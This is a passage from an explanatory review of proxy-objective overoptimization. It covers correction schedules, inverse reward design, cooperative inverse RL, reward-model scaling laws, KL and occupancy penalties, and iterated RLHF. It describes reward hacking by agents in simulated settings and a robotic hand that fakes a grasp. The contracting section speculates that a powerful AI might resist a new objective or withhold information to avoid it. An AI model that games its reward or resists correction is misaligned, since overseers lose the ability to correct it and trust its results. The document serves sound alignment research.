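Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsatisfying and unsurprising. The agent in the proof destroys well-being without gaining anything, whereas they want to study the harm caused by pursuing a proxy. They therefore assume an *efficient agent*, which lowers an unmentioned attribute only when doing so frees resources for an attribute it was told to raise.

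Formally, an efficient agent can move to a feasible state only if no other feasible state achieves at least as high a proxy score with smaller changes. "Smaller changes" means that every attribute is at least as close to its value at the last visit, and at least one is closer. The move to (2.01, 3, −10) fails this test, because lowering well-being by about 0.003 would have freed enough resource for the same watch time. The move from (2, 3, 3.585) to (3, 3, 3) passes, because all 4 units of resource taken from well-being go to watch time.

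Efficiency doesn't prevent overoptimization. In the original example, the platform's whole decline, down to a well-being of −10, involves no waste, so an efficient agent could cause it. Real agents also aren't always efficient. In SafeLife, agents early in training destroyed patterns just by wandering around.

### Naming the attributes that matter most now

If the agent is efficient, people can choose a proxy that is sure to help for a while. By Theorem 3, people who can name at most J attributes can do this by naming the J with the highest sensitivities in the current state, provided that each is strictly more sensitive than every attribute left out. The proxy is true utility with the attributes left out frozen at their current values. Within some region around the current state, called a neighbourhood, any efficient move that raises this proxy also raises true utility.

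On the platform, people who can name two attributes should start with watch time and quality, whose sensitivities are 0.361 and 0.180, compared with 0.120 for well-being. Moving a small amount x of resource from well-being to watch time raises true utility by about (0.361 − 0.120)x, and moving it to quality instead raises true utility by about (0.180 − 0.120)x.

Naming quality and well-being would be a mistake because the agent would take resources from watch time, where they add the most utility. Moving one unit from watch time to quality lowers true utility from 8.585 to 8.34.

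The proof of Theorem 3 generalizes this comparison:

1. An efficient agent spends all the resources it frees. If it left some idle, it could partly restore an attribute it had lowered and still have the same proxy score or better.
2. Resources that leave an unmentioned attribute therefore go to named ones, which have higher sensitivities. They add more utility where they arrive than they took from where they were.
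3. Sensitivities change as the agent moves, so this comparison is only approximate. But the gain grows in proportion to the distance moved, while the error grows with its square. Over a short enough distance, the gain is larger.

The published proof assumes that every named attribute rises, although an agent might also lower one to raise another. The efficiency argument covers this case too. If the agent lowered watch time to raise quality when watch time was the more sensitive attribute, undoing part of the swap would give a higher proxy score with smaller changes, so the swap wasn't efficient.

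### How long can people wait between visits?

Proposition 4 turns this local result into a procedure. At every visit, people work out which attributes are now the most sensitive and send a new proxy that includes them. If the agent's speed is below ε (unrelated to the ε in Proposition 3), it can't travel farther than ε × δ before the next visit. As long as every state within that distance lies inside the neighbourhood from Theorem 3, true utility is higher at the end of each interval than at the start, and people can repeat this for as many intervals as they like.

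Only the product of speed and interval matters, so an agent that works twice as fast needs twice as many visits.

Suppose the platform's agent lowers well-being by 0.1 a day. It gives the freed resource to watch time until watch time equals quality, then splits it between the two. Well-being reaches 3 shortly before the end of the sixth day. All three sensitivities are then 0.180, true utility is 9, and people should send OFF. If they send it later, true utility will be lower.

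| Days until the first visit | Well-being c | True utility U |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.98 | 9.00 |
| 14 | 2.18 | 8.75 |
| 21 | 1.48 | 8.30 |
| 30 | 0.58 | 7.57 |
| 60 | −2.42 | 4.73 |

People who come after two weeks have missed the best state but are still better off than at the start. If they come after about 17 days, they are worse off than at the start.

These figures depend on the route the agent takes. An efficient agent could instead put everything it takes from well-being into quality. When well-being reaches 3, quality is at 3.585 and watch time is still at 2, so quality and well-being have exchanged values and true utility is back at 8.585. Someone who doesn't know which route the agent will take can therefore count on an improvement for just under six days. Someone visiting weekly would find true utility at 8.99 with the first agent but at 8.54 with the second, slightly below where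 it began.

The second route also shows why people need to change the proxy. At (2, 3.585, 3), the sensitivities are 0.361 for watch time, 0.120 for quality and 0.180 for well-being, so people should drop quality from the proxy and include watch time and well-being. If the agent then moves 4 units of resource from quality to watch time, it reaches (3, 3, 3). Under the old proxy, well-being would have kept falling.

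Late correction can still repair reversible damage. Suppose people visit monthly and find well-being at 0.58 on day 30. Its sensitivity is now 0.96, against 0.13 for the others, so they choose well-being alone as the new proxy. If the agent restores it at the same speed, taking equally from watch time and quality, it passes the best state after 24 days. At the second monthly visit, well-being is back at 3.585 and utility is 8.755. Well-being is now the least sensitive attribute, so the recommended proxy is a + b again, and a month later utility is back at 7.57. People who follow the rule without looking ahead would keep the platform alternating between these two states forever. They would do better to switch the agent off when utility is 8.755.

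### Where the guarantee stops

The procedure gives no recommendation when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. On the platform, the proxy can name two of the three attributes, so this requires all three to be equally sensitive. If all the resource is in use, that happens only at the best state. With more attributes, or a proxy that names fewer of them, people can get stuck before reaching the best state.

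Suppose people can name only one attribute at a time. They start with watch time, and the agent happens to take 2 units of resource from quality. Watch time and quality now use 6 units each, well-being still uses 12, and true utility is 8.755. Moving resources from well-being to the other two would raise utility. But if people name watch time, the agent may take from quality again, and if they name quality, it may take from watch time. Either would lower utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove convergence to the best state only for correction combined with preservation.

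The guarantee also weakens as the sensitivities of named and unmentioned attributes approach a tie, because the gain from each transfer shrinks, and so does the neighbourhood in which that gain outweighs the error. An interval between visits that was short enough at the start can therefore be too long near the end. For example, if well-being is at 3.05 and utility at 8.998, a further fall of 0.5 in well-being before the next visit lowers utility to about 8.91. To avoid this, people would have to visit more often, slow the agent down, or stop early.

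Finally, people must know how sensitive true utility is to each attribute, including the ones they leave out of the proxy. Neth doubts that they can, since proxies exist because some attributes are hard to measure. He suggests *chill optimization*, which requires people to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. They write the best proxy they can, let the agent work, and stop it when things seem to be getting worse. Then they look for a better proxy and try again.

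With daily visits on the platform, utility is 8.995 on day 5, 9.000 on day 6 and 8.993 on day 7. People would see the drop on day 7 and stop. They would have lost less than 0.01 in utility by not knowing the sensitivities.

Neth's strategy doesn't guarantee improvement over the starting state, because true utility may fall from the outset. If the platform starts at (3, 3, 3), people who visit daily stop at a true utility of 8.995, and those who visit monthly stop at 7.05. An efficient agent limits what people can lose in one interval, but with the wasteful agent of Proposition 3, they could lose almost everything before they noticed anything.

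### Contracts that people plan to renegotiate

Economists study a similar procedure, in which two parties who expect to learn more later may deliberately sign an incomplete contract and plan to renegotiate it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this with planned iteration on an AI system's objective. The paper treats gaps in the objective as routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan from the start to revise it. Designers also have to decide when to release the system, since waiting gives them time to learn what the objective should include.

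When two people renegotiate a contract, the one who benefits from the old terms can demand payment for accepting new ones, unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's obedient agent. Economists call this risk *hold-up*. The old contract determines how much that person would give up, and so how much the change will cost.

A sufficiently powerful AI agent might similarly resist a new objective unless the change had enough value under the old one. It might also withhold information that would lead people to make the change. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this part of their argument speculative, but it implies that designers should write the first objective to be easy to replace. They add that an agent uncertain about its objective may value human input, an idea that the off-switch game makes precise.

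Frequent inspection can also do harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a 1997 model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in which a worker puts less effort into learning about a problem when a well-informed boss may overrule them. The boss can sometimes do better by remaining uninformed, because the worker can then believe a promise not to interfere. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, more visits never hurt, because the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects people to do.

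Contracts between people have another advantage over a sequence of proxies, because they include terms that nobody wrote down. Suppose a removal worker is paid for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase anyway. She knows her employer could charge her for the damage or fire her, and she would feel bad about breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over, and people couldn't add vases to its objective until the next visit.

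The right behaviour depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, perhaps nobody will care about the vase, unless it is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want agents that can predict which actions a community would judge wrongful and count those judgments against the actions, instead of following a fixed set of norms programmed in by designers. This would protect unmentioned attributes between visits, but they offer it as a research programme and don't have a working method.

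### Asking only what affects the decision

People have limited time to correct an agent, so the choice of questions matters. Researchers in *preference elicitation* look for questions whose answers would change what the agent should do. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies this to an agent that knows how its actions affect the world but has only a range of possible values for each reward.

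They choose a policy, or plan of action, by *minimax regret*. The regret of policy f under reward function r is

regret(f, r) = (best value any policy could get under r) − (value of f under r).

Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret, across all the possible reward functions, is smallest. If that regret is 5, the agent will do at most 5 units worse than the best policy, whichever of those reward functions turns out to describe what people want.

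This can make an exact objective unnecessary. Suppose watch time and quality each have a weight of 1 in true utility on the platform, and people know only that the weight on well-being lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If the agent uses a well-being weight of about 0.94, it ends within about 0.13 units of the best attainable utility wherever the true weight lies in that range. If people can accept that loss, they don't need to answer any more questions about the weight.

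If the loss is too large, the agent asks whether one reward is at least b, where b is halfway between the current bounds on that reward. Either answer halves the range. The agent chooses which reward to ask about based on how wide each range is and how often the rewarded action would come up, either under its current policy or under the rival policy that would make it regret its choice most. It has no reason to ask about a reward that neither policy would collect.

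Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, it took fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions to find a provably optimal policy and fewer than 50 to get close. By the end, the ranges still had 67.8 percent of their original total width. A method that always asked about the widest range narrowed them to 15.6 percent, but its policies improved more slowly.

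A second test involved dividing computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret had fallen almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12 percent of the combinations.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's procedure, people have to work out the sensitivities themselves at each visit, whereas Regan and Boutilier's agent chooses what to ask and has a bound on how much reward it could lose because of what it still doesn't know. But the true reward has to lie within the initial ranges, and the questions can only be about states that somebody has described, so an attribute nobody has thought of would have no range to narrow. Regan and Boutilier also set aside the problem that people may confuse the immediate reward of a state with its usefulness for reaching other states, which Marklund and colleagues later showed could have severe effects.

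### Treating the objective as evidence

The agents in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model take each proxy literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should instead treat its stated objective as evidence about the true one, and interpret it in light of the situations its designers had in mind.

They imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass where possible. She tests it on maps with grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava, which her objective doesn't penalize. An agent that takes the objective literally treats the missing penalty as permission to drive across the lava. An agent that knows about the tests can reason that an objective with a large lava penalty would have led to the same behaviour on those maps, so the missing penalty is no evidence of whether Alice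 wants it to avoid lava.

The method assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that work well in the training environment. If w* stands for the weights in the true objective and w̃ for the weights in the proxy, then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · w* · φ̃).

Here φ̃ lists the average features, such as squares of grass crossed, that an agent maximizing the proxy would produce in training. The product w* · φ̃ measures how good that behaviour is by the true objective. A larger β means more trust in the designer's skill. The agent starts with a prior probability for each possible w* and uses Bayes' rule to infer the true weights from the proxy. Weights on lava that were equally plausible before Alice wrote her proxy remain equally plausible afterwards.

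If the agent maximized expected reward, it would ignore this uncertainty and act as if the average of the possible weights were certain to be correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of possible weights and have the agent choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample.

They tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while 5 percent of the squares on the test maps were lava. The cautious agent went into lava less often than one that took the proxy literally, even when it had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw numbers for each square, with typical values that depended on the terrain. Avoiding lava was much harder when the proxy relied on a classifier with categories only for dirt, grass and targets, since it could misclassify lava as a target.

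Unlike a plain change of proxy, this lets the agent recognize between visits that its objective no longer fits the situation. Suppose the platform's designers had tested their agent only where nothing it did could affect well-being. The agent would know that it could not infer the value of well-being from a + b, and the worst-case rule would discourage it from lowering well-being. It would probably keep well-being near 3.585 and end in the same state as it did with preservation, short of the best state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, since their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one.

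For this reason, they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the agent starts with an ordinary designed reward and then asks people about the states where it is most uncertain. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true objective. It assumes that designers' errors are random, but people who forget an attribute once may well forget it every time.

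*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) applies the same idea to several proxies at once. A designer writes a separate proxy for each environment, which is easier than finding one that works in all of them. The robot treats these proxies as independent evidence about a single true reward. Repeated correction produces a similar set of proxies, each suited to the state in which people chose it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent discards the old proxy when it gets a new one, but an agent that first received a + b and later a + c could combine them and infer that people value all three attributes.

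### When people correct in order to teach

People who know that the agent is learning have a reason to choose corrections that teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows the parameter θ that determines it. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it by observing the human's actions. Neither player is rewarded separately for teaching or learning, but both benefit when the robot learns what the human wants.

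In their example, the human and the robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The human goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.51, and the robot initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the human makes what is most valuable, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot expects this from anyone with θ above 0.5, so its mean estimate of θ rises to 0.75, and it makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. But if both players understand that one of each signals a nearly even preference, the human can make one paperclip and one staple. These are worth 0.02 less than two paperclips, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

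The best demonstration of a task is therefore not always the best way to teach what matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for such games in general, and they expect users to depart from expert behaviour to communicate. They also prove that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about θ. This makes the best pair of strategies much easier to compute than in most games of this kind, though computing it can still be very hard.

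In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's procedure, people choose each proxy based on what the agent will do before the next correction. In a cooperative game, they might instead accept a smaller gain now in return for an agent that needs less correction later.

This works only if the human and the robot agree on what each action signals. If the robot takes the paperclip and staple at face value while the human means them as a lesson, or the other way round, it can draw the wrong conclusion. The best pair of strategies assumes that the two can coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. The game also assumes that the human knows θ completely and that θ never changes. Someone who has forgotten about well-being can't teach the robot to value it, even with carefully chosen examples.

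## What do experiments on trained models show?

Developers of language models already use rough versions of both remedies. They preserve attributes by keeping a model's outputs close to those of its starting version, and they correct the objective by collecting new human judgments as the model changes. The objectives are learned from a limited number of examples, so they can be wrong even if nobody forgot to include anything. Most experiments replace the human judges with a program so that researchers can look up the "true" score of every output.

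### The gold score rises, then falls

By 2022 researchers had often noticed overoptimization in language models but had rarely measured it carefully, since that takes a very large number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large reward model. This *gold* model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. In every comparison of two answers, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and used them as proxies.

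They then optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and they keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model to raise its proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

Gao and colleagues describe the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and its starting version:

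- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The starting model scores 0. The number α reflects the early benefit of optimization, and β reflects how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at a distance of d = α/2β for best-of-n, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Optimizing slightly past the peak therefore loses part of the gain, and continuing far past it makes the model worse than the starting model.

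Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal error, because ordinary random noise in the proxy can't explain it. Optimization leads to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, and the proxy's scores for such answers are less reliable. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They compare this with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because a proxy that never learned to respond to a relevant feature effectively omits it.

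Better proxies delayed the damage from overoptimization. β fell smoothly as the reward models grew. More comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference, but using four times as many different comparisons improved the results substantially. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues tried only those two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

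Some later methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments of which answer is better replace the gold score. A simple quadratic in d fits about as well, so the exact formula remains uncertain. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

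### What a KL penalty changes

The gold score falls once the model has moved too far. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty on that distance helped only in the way early stopping does, by limiting how far the model moved. They trained with several penalty strengths and found that the gold score depended on the distance moved, whatever the penalty. At any given distance, the penalized models had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores, so the penalty widened the gap between the two.

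Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Their training algorithm also limits how far the model moves in each update, and for reasons they don't know, that indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

Choosing a KL limit is difficult partly because a model can reword all its answers without making them better or worse, or change a few crucial words while barely increasing KL. Reinforcement learning also increased KL far more than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a limit that is safe for one method may be useless or harmful for the other.

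A KL penalty is also much weaker than the rule in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 2, which holds every unmentioned attribute fixed. The penalty limits only the total amount of change, so the optimizer will make whichever changes raise the proxy score fastest.

### Penalizing changes in where the agent goes

For an agent that acts over many steps, small changes in its choices can add up. Suppose an agent in a long corridor used to step left or right with equal probability and now steps right 60 percent of the time. The KL divergence between its old and new choices is only about 0.02 per step. But after 1,000 steps, the new agent will be about 200 squares to the right on average, while the old agent would typically have ended within about 32 squares of where it started. A complete change in actions can also leave the world unchanged, as when an agent switches to a different button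 that has the same effect.

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan penalize changes in *occupancy*, how often an agent visits each state or takes each action in each state. For a chatbot that answers one prompt and stops, a KL penalty on occupancy equals the usual KL penalty, because its answer doesn't affect which prompt it receives. The two penalties differ when actions affect what happens next.

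They define *reward hacking* relative to a *reference policy*, which is some existing way of acting, such as what human drivers do. The proxy must first be reasonable to optimize, so its reward has to correlate positively with the true reward across the situations that the reference policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if maximizing the proxy then brings less true reward than the reference policy does. Like Neth's Actual Balance, this definition compares the outcome with what people already had rather than with the best they could have had.

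We can see why a penalty on occupancy follows from this definition. Rescale both rewards so that, under the reference policy, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let X be the true reward, Y the proxy reward and r the correlation between them. Then

Y = rX + √(1 − r²) · Z,

where Z is the part of the proxy that has no correlation with the true reward. An agent that raises Y might be raising X, or it might only be raising Z. How much it can raise Z depends on how far its occupancy has moved from that of the reference policy. If χ² (the chi-squared divergence) is the sum of the squared changes in occupancy, each divided by the original occupancy, then the average of Z can rise by at most √χ². Therefore

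true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8. If χ² is 1 and the proxy reward has risen by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward has risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375. If χ² is 4 and the proxy reward has risen by 1.2, the guaranteed gain is zero. An agent that maximizes the proxy gain minus the square-root term therefore maximizes the guaranteed gain in true reward, without being told which part of the proxy is wrong.

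Researchers have tested these penalties in four simulated settings where agents are known to exploit the proxy.

| Setting | What is wrong with the proxy | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | It omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | It puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
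| Self-driving cars joining a motorway | It rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Blocks the slip road so that traffic on the motorway stays fast |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | It counts tomatoes that only look watered | Stays at a sprinkler that makes them all look watered |

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) summarizes Laidlaw and colleagues as finding that penalties based on states often lead to better performance. Basing the penalty on states seems to matter more than which divergence it uses. In the pandemic setting, a KL penalty on state occupancy gave the best result, even though the inequality suggests a chi-squared penalty.

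How well these penalties work depends heavily on the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that a strong penalty keeps the agent close to the reference policy's own performance, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy again. Laidlaw and colleagues used reasonably good reference policies. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the method without such a policy, they chose the best penalty for each setting using the true reward, which a real designer couldn't do. Even with this advantage, the method did worse than repairing the objective with feedback.

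### How much optimization can the feedback support?

The distance a model can safely move also depends on how much feedback its reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no simple formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

In their mathematical model, the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. People supply M comparisons between pairs of answers, and each answer has probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. If the optimized model may move at most K from its starting version in KL divergence, its average improvement in quality is at most

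σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The data limit the improvement because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers suit a given prompt, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is typically about σ√(2 log N) above the average. Even someone who knew the exact quality of every compared answer couldn't exceed this limit. The other limit, which grows with √K, matches the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow at the same rate as log(pM), because a smaller K misses possible improvements and a larger one risks overoptimization.

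Additional data therefore helps very little. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit by only about 37 percent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They measured the highest gold score reached when each proxy selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxies, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak score, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 percent, though √(log M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. The peak score still grew slowly with M when the researchers added random errors that reversed about a third of the labels.

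The theory explains how high the peak is but not why the score falls afterwards. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate from the comparisons, so its average score is always correct, and further optimization stops helping but never does harm. Trained reward models are worse estimates. The theory also assumes that people choose what to compare before they know anything about the answers' quality. Aouad and colleagues leave open what happens when people choose new comparisons based on what the model has learned to do.

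### Fresh feedback in rounds

Gao and colleagues made a prediction about this. In *iterated RLHF*, developers optimize the model for a while, collect comparisons of its new answers, train a new reward model and optimize again. Suppose that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances moved in each round add up. If the model covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, its final gold score is

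R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gain over a single round of the same distance is βd log k. Under these assumptions, each round gives as much improvement as the first, so four rounds that each stop at the peak would give four times the improvement of one. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short, but did not test it.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a language model with 410 million parameters, using AlpacaFarm, a collection of 52,000 instructions for studying human feedback. A gold model with 7 billion parameters stood in for people. In each round, it compared pairs of the current language model's answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a proxy with 70 million parameters on these comparisons. They then optimized the language model against the proxy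 for 6,000 steps with a weak KL penalty. They repeated nearly every experiment eight times with different random seeds.

Developers who work in rounds have to make three choices, and Wolf and colleagues compared several options for each.

| Choice | Options | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the new reward model | The latest; all so far; a fixed-size sample of all so far | All so far |
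| Score to optimize | The latest reward model's; the average or lowest score of all the models; the score of one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
| Version of the language model to start from | The original; the latest; a blend | The original |

Repeated feedback helped. After one round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence exceeded about 200, falling below the starting model's. After four rounds, it stayed positive at such divergences, whichever comparisons the researchers used to train the reward model. Pooling all past comparisons gave the highest gold scores, especially at divergences between 50 and 200.

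With pooling, the fourth round's reward model has four times as many comparisons as the first round's. Gao and colleagues had already found that more data reduces overoptimization, so the pooled results alone don't show that fresh data is better. The reward models trained only on the latest comparisons are a fairer test, because they had no more data than the first round's model. They still did much better. The new comparisons covered the kinds of answers that the optimized model had begun to write, where the first reward model had failed.

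Most of the improvement came early, and gains diminished after about three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth, regardless of the researchers' choices. The average scores also hid part of the problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, they found that the two diverged again at large distances in every round, though most quickly in the first.

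The results depended heavily on which model each round started from. When each round continued from the latest version of the language model, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. That model had overoptimized and its answers had become less varied, which limited later training. Blending the latest version with its own starting point gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover. Returning to the original model each time was the most reliable option, although it discards whatever the model learned in earlier rounds. With a larger proxy of 160 million parameters, the blend worked considerably better, and so did combining several reward models.

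These results don't support the hope that each round will be as valuable as the first. But they aren't a clean test of Gao and colleagues' formula, which assumes that each round continues where the last one stopped. The most successful method started over each round. The runs that did continue had often gone well past their peak before new feedback arrived, and they might have done better if they had been stopped earlier.

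Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee also depends on people intervening soon enough. Wolf and colleagues' failed runs show that a late correction can fail even if the new objective is better than the old one. Developers can recover by restoring an old copy of the model, but they can't undo the harm to platform users whose well-being has already fallen or to a patient who received too little insulin.

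### Repairing an objective that people wrote

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the reward model starts each round knowing nothing about what people want except what the comparisons reveal. But designers can often write down an objective that is mostly right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the written objective and learn a correction to it:

corrected reward = written reward + g,

where g is a neural network that looks at one step of the agent's behaviour. At first g is zero, so the agent pursues the written objective. In each round, the researchers train an agent on the corrected reward and compare complete records of its behaviour with records from a reference policy. They add these comparisons to all the earlier ones and train g again.

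Comparing the agent with the reference policy focuses attention on what has gone wrong. If people prefer the reference policy's behaviour but the written objective gives the agent a higher score, the objective must have overrated something the agent did. There are two ways to fix the ranking, since g can lower the agent's score or raise the reference policy's. The method favours lowering the agent's score. It does this by training g on a sum of three terms:

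1. The first is the usual penalty for disagreeing with people's preferences.
2. The second keeps g close to zero for both records if the written objective already ranked them correctly.
3. The third keeps g close to zero for the preferred record if the written objective ranked the pair wrongly.

The second and third terms count for less as comparisons accumulate, so enough evidence can still overrule them.

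Suppose the imaginary platform's written objective is a + b, well-being has a lower bound of 0, and the starting state is the reference. The agent drives well-being to 0, which raises the proxy score from 5 to 7.05 but lowers true utility from 8.585 to 7.05, so people prefer the starting state. To rank the agent's state below the starting state, g has to subtract more than 2.05 from its score. The agent then tries the next most rewarding state, and people reject that too. If g lowers the scores of only the states that people reject, and the agent keeps watch time and quality equal, this continues until well-being rises to about 1.9, where people no longer prefer the starting state.

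At that point the comparisons lead to no further changes, even though utility is about 8.585 and could be 9. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a similar case, in which their method improves on the reference policy but stops before reaching the best option. They also prove that once the agent's behaviour stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof needs strong assumptions, including error-free preferences over every possible pair of records.

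The experiments used the four settings in the table above, with labels calculated from the true reward plus random error. Each round took 361 comparisons for the tomato and traffic settings, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. The comparisons require fewer records than these totals suggest, since pairing 19 records from the agent with 19 from the reference policy produces 361 comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their method with learning a reward from scratch, learning an additive correction in the ordinary way, and versions of both that penalize changes in occupancy.

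After two rounds, their method was well ahead of all the alternatives in three settings and did about as well as learning from scratch in the traffic setting. It matched or beat every alternative by the end, and its agents outperformed the reference policy in all four settings. The researchers repeated the main comparison with nine random seeds. In every setting except traffic, the method's advantage over each alternative that learned from feedback was statistically significant in at least one round.

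The alternatives struggled in the tomato grid for different reasons. After 1,800 comparisons, the method that learned from scratch had data showing that people preferred agents that visited more tomatoes. It learned to reward every visit to a tomato, so its agent stayed on one plant forever. This is the confusion between means and ends that Marklund and colleagues describe. The ordinary correction method compared the agent's own runs, which all headed for the sprinkler, so people's preferences provided information only about the few tomatoes along the way.

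The method doesn't need a good reference policy. Even one that acted at random gave similar results, because it still provided a contrast with the agent. But the written objective must contain some useful information. In the tomato grid, when the researchers replaced the objective with a random network, the method never came close to the best behaviour.

Two other tests suggest caution. In the tomato grid, performance dropped when the labels became noisier, so that a pair that previously had a 90 percent chance of a correct label had only a 75 percent chance. When the researchers trained new agents on the repaired objectives for longer than before, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic settings but eventually declined in the insulin setting. The repaired insulin objective could withstand somewhat more optimization than it had received during the repair, but not an unlimited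 amount.

### What a simulated person leaves out

In all these experiments on feedback, the simulated person already has the right values and applies them to whatever the agent does. The pandemic setting is closest to the problem of a missing attribute, because the written objective omits the political cost of lockdowns. But the simulated labels include it from the first comparison. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons can convey an omitted attribute to the agent when the person making them notices it and weights it properly, but not that a real person would notice it.

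Suppose the gold model in the platform example counts only watch time and quality. As the agent lowers well-being to 0, the gold score rises from 5 to 7.05, so the experiment looks like a success even though people are worse off. More rounds of feedback from this gold model would only make the agent better at raising a score that omits well-being.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it measures the mismatch between a reward model and the labels it learned from, not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to look as if it had grasped a ball, and the people watching approved. A gold model that made the same mistake would have scored the apparent grasp as a success.

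Simulated labellers can also make comparisons that real people would find tedious. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' labels depend on the total true reward over a long stretch of behaviour, 192 steps in the pandemic setting and up to 1,920 in the insulin setting. To label the insulin data, a doctor would have to compare two long series of doses and glucose readings more than a thousand times per round. The researchers say that paying experts to do this would have been prohibitively expensive. Shorter clips would be easier to judge, but they cite evidence that people don't judge clips by adding up the reward in them, so simulated labels based on the total reward in short clips would be less realistic.

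The disappointing results probably carry over to real people better than the encouraging ones. If four rounds of perfectly consistent feedback leave some overoptimization, four rounds of comparisons from tired and inconsistent people are unlikely to remove it. But while a gold model only picks the better of two answers, a person who sees something wrong can also explain what it is, and the designers can then account for it in the objective.

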